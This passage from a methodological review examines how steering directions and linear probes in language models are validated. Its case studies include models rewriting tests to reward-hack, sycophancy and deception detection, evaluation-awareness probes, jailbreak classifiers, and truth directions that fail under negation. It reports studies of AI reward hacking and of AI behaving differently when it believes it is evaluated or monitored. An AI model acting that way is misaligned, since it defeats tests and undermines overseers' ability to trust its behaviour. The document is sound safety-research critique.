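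In the same paper, Wu and Tang computed each direction again after reinforcement learning and found that its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. They took this as a sign that training had left the concept representations almost unchanged. But they used the same sentences both times. If training barely alters the activations on those sentences, any labeling of them, even a random one, will give nearly the same direction before and after. The check supports using the old direction on the newly trained model, but it doesn't test whether the direction represents the concept.

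Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used a stricter split on a more realistic task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. A second language model, GLM-5, labeled sentence-length segments where Qwen either moved toward a hack or declined one. The direction runs from declining to hacking and comes from 24 transcripts, five of which contained no hacking segments.

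The researchers used eight more transcripts to choose among 16 candidate layers and to set other parameters, then ran 30 other problems twice each. The dataset has one transcript per problem, so holding out transcripts also held out problems. Without steering, Qwen hacked in 27% of the test runs. Meek and colleagues then capped the activation's component along the direction, which leaves it alone unless it exceeds a threshold:

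| Cap | Hacking on corrupted problems | Solved on the original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 73% |

They report every cap, so readers can see that the result does not depend on picking the best one. They also highlight a differently trained vector that eliminated hacking and raised the solve rate to 82%. Two of their 20 steering settings tied for this rate, the highest among them, and the gain was four more solved runs out of 60, which could easily be chance.

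The test problems still share a benchmark, a type of corruption and a set of tools with the construction data. A written instruction not to hack also cut the rate to 2%, so steering was not needed for this effect. However, an adversarial sentence in the user's message undid most of the instruction's benefit. Meek and colleagues also found that steering away from hacking pushes the model toward finishing its turn and submitting what it has, so the direction is not purely about hacking.

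### Tests on data from elsewhere

Activation addition builds each direction from one pair of prompts, so the direction is guaranteed to separate that pair. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They tested the resulting direction on public datasets, using classifiers that had no role in building it, and did not offer its separation of the original pair as evidence.

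One test used 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text. Adding the direction to OPT, an older open model from Meta, lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112. In another test, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Success rose from 44.5% to 56.4% for negative reviews and from 17.5% to 43.2% for positive ones, but the text became less fluent, with the standard measure of disfluency rising from about 9 to between 21 and 24. These effects on independent data support the claim that one pair of words can shift sentiment.

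The choice of settings is harder to assess. Turner and colleagues searched over layers and strengths, usually layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20, and they acknowledge that they don't report complete statistics for the search. If they scored any of these settings on the test prompts, the reported effects would be somewhat too large.

They disclose how they selected their sample completions. They tried contrast pairs until some worked, generated three completions for each, and printed the most compelling one. They left out one of 12 demonstrations because its completions were unimpressive. They also list failures, including adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate", and report that their anger direction and two others did not carry over to a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They took the unusual precaution of asking an outside researcher to choose sampling settings without knowing theirs, and the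 demonstrations worked with those settings too.

Li and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA directions on three other benchmarks without retuning them. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The larger gains on TruthfulQA are not a fair comparison, because these three tests are multiple-choice. On TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice version, steering raised accuracy by only about three points, so the effect seems to have carried over roughly intact on this measure. However, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for two of the three benchmarks, and Li and colleagues report no results for random directions on any of them, so part of the gain might not be specific to truthfulness.

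Zou and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to test directions built without truth labels. To extract a concept, they show the model various texts and ask how much of the concept each contains. For a function such as honesty, they contrast prompts that require it with reference prompts that do not. They report a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary accuracy on TruthfulQA. As they argue, unlabeled or self-generated texts avoid the biases of human annotators. But this method relies on the model's own understanding of a word such as "honesty" instead of a definition, and only an outside test can show whether the two agree. TruthfulQA provides such a test for truthful answers, but an honest model can still give wrong ones.

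Wu and Tang's most convincing evidence comes from a coding experiment. They let two small models edit the code that graded them during training and projected the models' attempts onto the three directions. The shortcut direction distinguished attempts that rewrote the tests from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. None of the 20 sentence pairs involved coding, so shared wording is unlikely to explain the shortcut direction's score.

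The deception and evaluation-awareness directions tracked hacking much less closely, even though they had the same perfect score on held-out pairs. That score could not be used to predict which direction would be useful. The deception and evaluation-awareness directions may still be correct, because a model can rewrite its tests without intending to deceive anyone. Testing them properly would require attempts independently labeled for deception or evaluation awareness.

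When Wu and Tang used the shortcut direction to penalize hacking during training, they also chose the penalty's strength partly from test results. On Phi-4-mini, they settled on a strength of 2 because hacking fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between strengths 1 and 2 and then leveled off. The same 24.9% is their main result for that model. The Llama result, a drop from 78.9% to 15.1%, is a cleaner test because they applied the strength chosen on Phi.

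To test on another domain, Meek and colleagues used 400 requests from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday writing tasks that a model can game. They used 91 to choose new steering strengths and tested on the other 309. The direction from the coding transcripts cut hacking from 42% to 28%. Their best result, a 6% hacking rate, is a weaker test of transfer because it came from a vector trained toward replies rewritten for this dataset. That vector also produced degenerate outputs 11% of the time.

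Mahadik and Skapars tested on the most varied held-out data, applying their persona axes to five deception and five sycophancy datasets that other researchers had built. Three of the deception datasets come from one benchmark and three of the sycophancy datasets from another, so the ten represent about six sources. The smallest test set has only 11 examples of each class. At that size, the AUROC of a direction unrelated to the behavior has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a score of 0.7 would be weak evidence that the direction tracks the behavior.

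The table compares the designs. It includes Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which extracts directions for traits such as sycophancy from a model's replies to contrasting instructions.

| Work | Direction built from | Test data | What the two share | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | Web prompts and film reviews | Little, apart from possible tuning | One pair can steer sentiment and toxicity |
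| Li and colleagues | Half of TruthfulQA | The other half, plus three outside benchmarks | Authors and question style; nothing obvious for the outside benchmarks | Steering makes answers more truthful |
| Zou and colleagues | Unlabeled prompts that name the concept | TruthfulQA | The model's own idea of the concept | Honesty can be read and controlled |
| Panickssery and colleagues, repeated by Im and Li | Multiple-choice pairs | Held-out and open-ended questions | Source of the questions, and format in the multiple-choice test | The difference of means steers best |
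| Anthropic's persona vectors | Replies to 20 questions | 20 other questions, among other tests | Author of the questions, and judge | Traits can be monitored and controlled |
| Siddique and colleagues | Sentence pairs about stereotypes | 150 prompts from another model | Topics | Steering reduces stereotypes more than prompting |
| Wu and Tang | 60 sentence pairs | 20 more pairs, then coding attempts | Recipe for the pairs; only the model for coding | The shortcut direction tracks hacking |
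| Meek and colleagues | 24 coding transcripts | 30 more problems, then writing tasks | Benchmark for the problems; judge for the writing tasks | Steering reduces hacking at little cost |
| Mahadik and Skapars | 16 personas | Ten outside datasets | Only the model and the broad behavior | Persona axes help probes generalize |

### When one model writes the prompts, the questions and the rubric

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to write prompts that make another model sycophantic, questions to test it, and a rubric to grade its replies. If the first model equates sycophancy with lavish praise, its prompts will ask for praise, and the direction will capture praise. Its test questions will also invite praise, for example by sharing a poem or a business plan, and replies with more praise will score higher on its rubric. Steering along the direction will then raise the score on questions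 not used to build it, and the researcher will report a sycophancy direction even though the test measured only praise.

This procedure does not reuse data. Shuffling the labels would reduce the score to chance, and testing on held-out questions would not lower it, because every question uses the same narrow idea of sycophancy. The direction may still miss a model that drops a correct answer when the user objects, without praising anyone. The result would be real evidence about praise, but the procedure is circular because it uses one author's idea of sycophancy both to build the direction and to decide whether it works.

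Anthropic's persona vectors come close to this design. The researchers give Claude the name and a short description of a trait, and it writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, 40 questions and a grading rubric. They use half of the questions to extract the direction and the other half for evaluation. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores replies with the rubric, and the researchers discard replies from the construction data if their scores don't match the instructions that produced them. They then choose the layer where steering works best. The held-out questions protect against the self-term, but Claude wrote both halves, and GPT-4.1-mini scores both with the same rubric. The researchers recognized the risk. They compared the judge's ratings with human ratings, and compared the questions with established benchmarks.

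Using the same judge to build and test a direction can be a problem even when the data come from different sources. In Meek and colleagues' study, GLM-5 labeled the hacking segments used to build the direction and also graded the replies to School of Reward Hacks. Against human labels of hacking, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.784. Random errors would only add noise to the direction. But if GLM-5 consistently labeled some harmless behavior as hacking, the direction would capture that behavior, steering would suppress it, and GLM-5 would score the change as a reduction in hacking. The corrupted programming problems are less exposed to this, since passing an impossible test is evidence of a hack regardless of how a judge labels it.

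Validation is less circular when different sources supply the training examples, test prompts and ratings. Siddique and colleagues built directions from StereoSet, an existing stereotype dataset, had DeepSeek R1 write 150 test prompts, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 10 for stereotyping. They applied the directions at layers 10 to 19 of a Mistral model with a fixed strength of 1. For race, steering lowered the average rating from 7.1 to 2.2, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 5.0. For gender, the two methods gave almost equal ratings, 4.3 with steering and 4.5 with asking.

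But independent judges can still give good ratings to the wrong behavior. In the toolkit's opening example, the unsteered model writes a stereotyped story about a Black man, while the steered model refuses to write one at all. A refusal contains no stereotypes, so it would get a good rating, and a direction that only increased refusals could do well on this test. Siddique and colleagues report neither a refusal rate nor results for random directions in this comparison. Either would help show whether the direction reduces stereotyping or only increases refusals.

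Researchers can use human ratings to check an automatic judge while still relying on it. Li and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers, then rated answers from the steered and unsteered models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. The automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness, but they saw no sign that it favored either model. When comparing two models, the absence of such favoritism matters more than the judge's average accuracy.

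A researcher could also measure how much a result depends on which model wrote the test materials. Two models from different companies would each write a full set of prompts, questions and rubrics from the same definition of the trait. The researcher would build a direction from each set and test both directions on both sets. If each direction raised the score by 40 points on its own set's test but by only 15 on the other's, most of the effect would be specific to one model's version of the trait. Similar gains on both tests would rule out that explanation, unless similar training data had led both models to produce the same narrow version. A test set written and graded by people would help detect that.

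## Does the direction track the concept or the wording of the prompts?

A direction that tracks only the format or wording of the prompts can still separate held-out examples perfectly if they share the same confound as the examples used to extract it. Researchers can check for this by changing the wording while keeping the concept fixed, or by measuring how well a classifier does from the text alone. Much of the evidence comes from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

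### Why held-out examples miss a shared confound

Suppose a researcher looks for an evaluation-awareness direction using multiple-choice benchmark questions as the positive examples and free-form user requests as the negative ones. The multiple-choice format shifts the model's activation by 6 along one axis, and a real evaluation shifts it by 1 along a perpendicular axis. Random noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. With enough examples, the difference of means is close to (6, 1), so it points mostly along the format axis.

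| Prompts compared | Average score, evaluation | Average score, deployment | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice evaluation, free-form deployment | 37 | 0 | over 0.999 |
| Both free-form | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Free-form evaluation, multiple-choice deployment | 1 | 36 | under 0.001 |

Leave-one-out, grouped hold-out and shuffled labels all use examples like those in the first row, so the direction would pass all three tests. It would pass even if evaluation had no effect on the activations, because format alone gives nearly the same AUROC. A direction along the second axis would score about 0.76 in all three rows, so a researcher who looked only at the first row would prefer the format direction.

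In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from users' opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova matched the two sets for length, then had another model rewrite the user messages as benchmark-style questions. The probe labeled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. When the rewrite changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the probe labeled almost none of them as evaluation. It also missed every free-form prompt from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark used to represent conversational evaluation.

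Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context. It labeled all the MuTual prompts as evaluation but only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages, which Devbunova takes as a sign that it had learned the context. But every deployment prompt still came from ShareGPT, and every free-form evaluation prompt was the first line of a MuTual dialogue. Such a line contains little to show that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have learned to recognize the dataset. The probe also flagged none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, but that result is hard to interpret because those prompts resemble requests that a malicious user might really send.

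### One concept, 36 framings

Even with the format fixed, a researcher has to choose how to tell the model that it is being evaluated. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only this choice. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six deployment framings, such as a private chat with an ordinary person, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair surrounded the same task text. Noël then built a difference-of-means direction from each pair in each of ten models.

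Two directions built with the same pair of framings, from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, so the self-term had almost no influence. Directions built with different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37. Each direction was therefore a very precise estimate of the effect of one wording. The gap remained (0.98 against 0.35) when Noël used only the last token instead of averaging activations over all the prompt's tokens, which might have given the framing's own words too much weight.

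The 0.37 figure includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3% of the directions' variance to a component common to all framings, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Based on these shares, two directions that share neither framing would have a cosine of about 0.27. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the framings have something in common, which could be evaluation or something narrower, such as a mention of being watched.

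Two earlier papers used such directions to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models and found that larger ones scored higher. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 and found that scores fell with size in the Gemma 2 family but rose and fell in Qwen 2.5. Both followed the method of *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, which studied only one model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

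Noël scored the 36 directions in much the same way, on 400 prompts labeled as testing or deployment. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table gives the scores for three directions in four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the oversight-team framing for evaluation and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
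|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 directions, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Thirty-six sets of normally distributed scores unrelated to size would span about the same range, because with only four models every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely. Each framing's trend was repeatable, which is better evidence than the range. When Noël split the scoring prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78 across framings, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of prompts.

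The correlations were also mixed in sign for six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, but most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2). Larger models in these families may therefore tend to score higher, but a researcher who used a single framing would have about a one-in-three chance of finding the opposite for Qwen3 and a one-in-six chance for OLMo-2.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

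Noël also split the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for 0.8%. Much of the rest came from interactions, because different framings ranked the models differently. The reliability of a ranking is

E = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × prompts)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

where k is the number of framings and n the number of sets of scoring prompts. A value of 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. With one framing and one set of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

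The 0.8% comes from only four Qwen2.5 models, and it could be low because those models are alike. The share was higher in Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%). But similarity among the Qwen2.5 models would not support the published comparison, in which their scores span 0.102. Averaged over all framings, their scores span 0.023.

Unstated details of the procedure also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the code that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers they searched and which tokens they dropped. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, a change in how a file encoded its line breaks reversed the sign of a headline result.

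The scoring prompts have the same confound as the worked example. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a prompt and ignores their order, separated the two kinds of held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated testing, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated deployment. A direction could therefore score well from format alone. This result does not show that text predicts the labels better than activations do, because the classifier was trained on these labels and the directions were not.

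Some framings may also have scored higher only because their directions lined up with the multiple-choice format. The framings might agree more if the scoring prompts did not have this confound.

### The floor for a best-layer score

Even a direction unrelated to evaluation would score above zero, because the method counts distance from 0.5 on either side and keeps the best layer. That score is the baseline for a real direction. To estimate it, Noël took the contrastive pairs behind Manek's directions, randomly flipped the signs of the differences 200 times, and scored each new direction at its best layer.

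The floors were 70% to 116% of the published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. Noël used two prompt formats from Manek's released code, which gave the 7B model floors of 0.220 and 0.203, compared with its published score of 0.190. No model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with both formats, though one did with the first format and two others did with the second.

Chance variation in the prompts is too small to explain floors this high. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The testing and deployment prompts differ in so many ways that almost any direction partly separates them.

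Sign-flipped directions can also resemble the original, as they did in SteerCheck, which would make the floor too high. That probably doesn't explain the floors for Manek's directions, because random vectors gave similar floors. But it is a serious problem for the floors Noël computed for the 36 framings. There, a single pair recovers the full direction with a cosine of 0.99, so most relabeled directions should point almost exactly along the original or against it.

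### What the reanalysis changes

Noël's clearest test of the earlier claims examined whether the number of layers explains the correlation between score and model size. A model with more layers has more chances to reach a high best-layer score, which could make larger models look more aware. Noël estimated this advantage and subtracted it from Chaudhary and colleagues' scores. The correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the scaling result held.

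The trend remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Noël could not compute a floor from relabeled directions, because that would have required running all 15 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has checked whether the trend holds with other framings.

Manek also reported that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, it was 97% of the way through the model at 3 billion parameters and 2% at 14 billion. Noël resampled the scoring prompts and found that the best layer moved across 26% of a model's layers in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers had nearly the same AUROC. Noël calls the shift with model size "not identified", meaning that the data cannot establish it. This may be too harsh for some models, since the reported jump in Qwen is larger than the widest of these spreads. Manek could settle the question by publishing the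 spread for each model.

Noël attributes the papers' disagreement about the effect of size to their prompts, since both results fall within the range that the 36 framings produced. But both papers appear to have used the same 203 contrastive pairs from the original evaluation-awareness project, so the wording of those pairs cannot explain the disagreement. The papers tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template, the markup that separates the turns of a conversation, substantially changed the best score for one model.

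They had also left Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because these models might have seen the test data during training. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 framings. An unusual pattern with one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

Two of the released score files store layers and prompts in the opposite order from the others, and the sign of the published relationship with size depends on which order is correct. The discrepancy is unresolved. Noël contacted both groups of authors about the files but reports no reply.

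Noël designed the 36 framings instead of sampling them from prompts researchers had used, so the size of the framing effect partly reflects how varied Noël made them. The study shows that a score from one framing is a poor way to compare models, but it doesn't test whether models represent being evaluated.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

The usual text-only baseline is a linear classifier trained on the word counts of each example, with less weight given to words that appear in many examples (TF-IDF). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this baseline and a rule that always predicts the more common label.

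Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only word counts doesn't settle what the probe detects. The model computes its activations from the text, so a concept expressed in distinctive words will be easy to find in both the text and the activations. If the probe and the baseline perform equally well, the probe may or may not rely on those words. If the probe performs better, it may still depend on a confound that word counts don't capture, such as word order.

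| What the classifiers detect | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers, Gemma-3-12B | 0.91–0.97 | 0.01–0.03 higher |
| Sycophantic answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84–0.88 | 0.03–0.08 higher |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.981 | 0.932 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.903 | 0.952 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 |
| Unsafe requests, alarming words in both classes | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
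| Unsafe requests, from another benchmark | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |

The narrow margins for sycophancy come from *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). On Gemma, the lead is 0.01 to 0.03, which gives little reason to think the activations capture more than the wording of the answers.

The jailbreak, toxicity and sentiment results come from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026). The comparison favors the text classifier because it trained on labeled examples from each dataset, while the probes were trained on one Qwen model and transferred to another without new labels. The text classifier's win on jailbreaks also reflects the dataset's wording, since no jailbreaks remained when Lee and Kondor removed every test prompt containing one of the 50 most predictive words.

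On test sets built so that the positive and negative examples had similar vocabularies, the text classifier's score for toxicity fell from 0.904 to 0.706 and the probe's fell from 0.951 to 0.852. The probe's lead grew from 0.047 to 0.146, so ordinary test prompts had hidden most of it. For jailbreaks, both scores fell by about 0.15 and the text classifier stayed ahead.

The two rows on unsafe requests come from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The probes clearly beat the text classifier on held-out types of request. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless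 requests that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

A probe can also outperform a text classifier because the classifier had too little training data. Tsatsos trained both on only 450 prompts. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity experiment, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text which words have similar meanings, while a word-count classifier has to learn each word's significance from the labels. Researchers should therefore report the text classifier's performance at several training sizes.

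Probes have outperformed text-based classifiers more clearly in other studies. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe trained on synthetic conversations did much better than a word-count classifier on outside datasets. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should act or abstain, probes beat a text classifier only modestly before the model reasoned about its decision, but by a wide margin afterward. However, the text classifier was given only the original input. The later comparison would be fairer if its input also included the reasoning the model had written.

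### Changing the wording and keeping the concept

A researcher can remove a known confound by counterbalancing the prompts used to build the direction. In the worked example, this would mean adding equal numbers of free-form evaluation prompts and multiple-choice deployment prompts. Format would then cancel from the difference of means, leaving (0, 1). Counterbalancing works only for confounds the researcher has thought of. Balancing the format can still leave the source of the prompts unbalanced, as in Devbunova's four sets.

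Closely matching the pairs used to build a direction doesn't remove confounds from the test set. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 closely matched pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested how well the direction separated real conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark. In each of six models, it had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer and beat random directions. But the two sets of test prompts also differ in source and style, so the direction may have beaten random ones by tracking those differences.

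A more direct check compares how far the score moves when the concept changes with how far it moves when only the wording changes. *CG-Probes* (2026) applied this check to two graded properties of patients' questions. For one property, changing the grade while keeping the topic moved the score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and for the other, 6.2 times as far. The score moved in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases.

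Deleting a suspicious phrase is a quicker check, but the result can be ambiguous. The forum post *Probing is not enough; a validity audit for any probe* describes a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. Deleting the tag that marked the user as free-tier lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The author concluded that the probe had detected the tag and not a belief. But the tag was also the model's evidence that it was being monitored, so deleting it would have removed a real belief too. Replacing the tag with the same fact in different words would distinguish the two explanations. The same post describes a refusal direction that passed a stricter test. On prompts whose harmful and harmless versions shared trigger words, the direction had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics.

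Using several independently written sets of prompts helps with confounds that nobody anticipated. Based on the variance shares above, averaging all 36 of Noël's directions would raise the common component from 27% of the variance to about 70%. Noël estimates that researchers would need about nine framings to rank models with a reliability of 0.80, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. When Noël treated the evaluation and deployment framings as separate sources of variation, the estimate rose to 56 evaluation framings.

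Few papers compare directions from several sets of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares directions from four, but one is a subset of another. Sets written by different people are more useful than many variations by one author, because one author's variations may all share the same idea of what an evaluation looks like. Reporting every set's score also lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

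The hardest test uses prompts whose surface cues point to the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it would change anything in the world. One misleading prompt mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory lookup, but the prompt already includes the number requested.

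On ordinary test prompts, the probes got all three labels right 92–95% of the time, compared with 83–86% for text-only classifiers. On 220 misleading prompts, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers to 36–39%. The gap widened partly because Choo and colleagues selected prompts with cues likely to mislead a classifier that relies on words. The probes' own drop of about 30 points is easier to interpret. They had captured more than the vocabulary, but much of their accuracy on ordinary prompts had depended on cues that happened to agree with the label.

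## Do truth directions carry over to other kinds of statement?

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly tested the claim that language models represent truth along a single direction. Most of these tests hold out a whole type of statement when fitting the direction. A direction fitted to simple facts often works on other subjects, but it often fails on other tasks. It can also fail or reverse on negated sentences, depending on the layer and model.

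### Early evidence and the problem of negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes–no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
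2. Record an activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the answer word alone no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimizing (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets. Burns and colleagues suggested that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth.

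The method doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true", so they scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. If they also did this in the transfer experiments, a direction that reversed completely on a new dataset would have counted as a perfect transfer.

A truth probe can do worse than guessing on a new kind of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small neural networks as probes. They trained the probes on statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81–83% at three late layers of LLaMA 30B, but fell to 37–41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated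 facts only to 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs of sentences and their negations. Accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, which satisfies both parts of the training objective without using any information about truth.

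Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this again with simpler sentences and several kinds of probe, including difference-of-means probes. Each of their main datasets uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements translating Spanish words.

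They also checked whether the probes were only detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. On negated translations, truth and probability correlated at −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on such datasets, so plausibility alone can't explain how well the truth probes transferred.

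The datasets did not always share a truth direction, though. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, as they would if the model's representations did not depend on whether a statement contained "larger" or "smaller". In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate along a common direction in both datasets.

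### How a truth direction reverses

Marks and Tegmark explain the reversals with two features, truth and close association. "Paris" is closely associated with "France" but not with "Japan". Closely associated pairs appear in the true affirmative sentences and the false negated ones.

Suppose a layer represents truth along one axis with strength 1 and association along a perpendicular axis with strength 3. The difference of means for affirmative sentences is then (2, 6).

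| Sentence | True? | Activation (truth, association) | Score along (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −3) | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 3) | 16 |

The truth direction has an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones. Testing it on more held-out affirmative sentences would not reveal this failure on negation.

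If truth has strength g and association has strength a, the gap between true and false negated sentences is proportional to g² − a². The direction therefore reverses when association is stronger, gives no separation when the two are equal, and transfers when truth is stronger. The cosine similarity between the directions from affirmative and negated sentences is

(g² − a²) / (g² + a²)

Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels the association and leaves only truth. Marks and Tegmark found that adding each statement's opposite to the training data improved transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated statements may have helped so little because the training data also contained about 16,000 other statements, almost all affirmative.

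In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) developed a two-dimensional account along these lines. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then roughly

h ≈ average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence is negated. Affirmative sentences alone give t_G + t_P, and negated sentences alone give t_G − t_P. In the example, association corresponds to τp.

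Their probe handles negation with a second direction, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). The probe finds one direction by regressing the truth labels on the activations and the other by training a classifier to tell affirmative from negated sentences. A final classifier combines the two scores.

### Does the layer or the model explain the failures?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 but generalized well in the middle layers.

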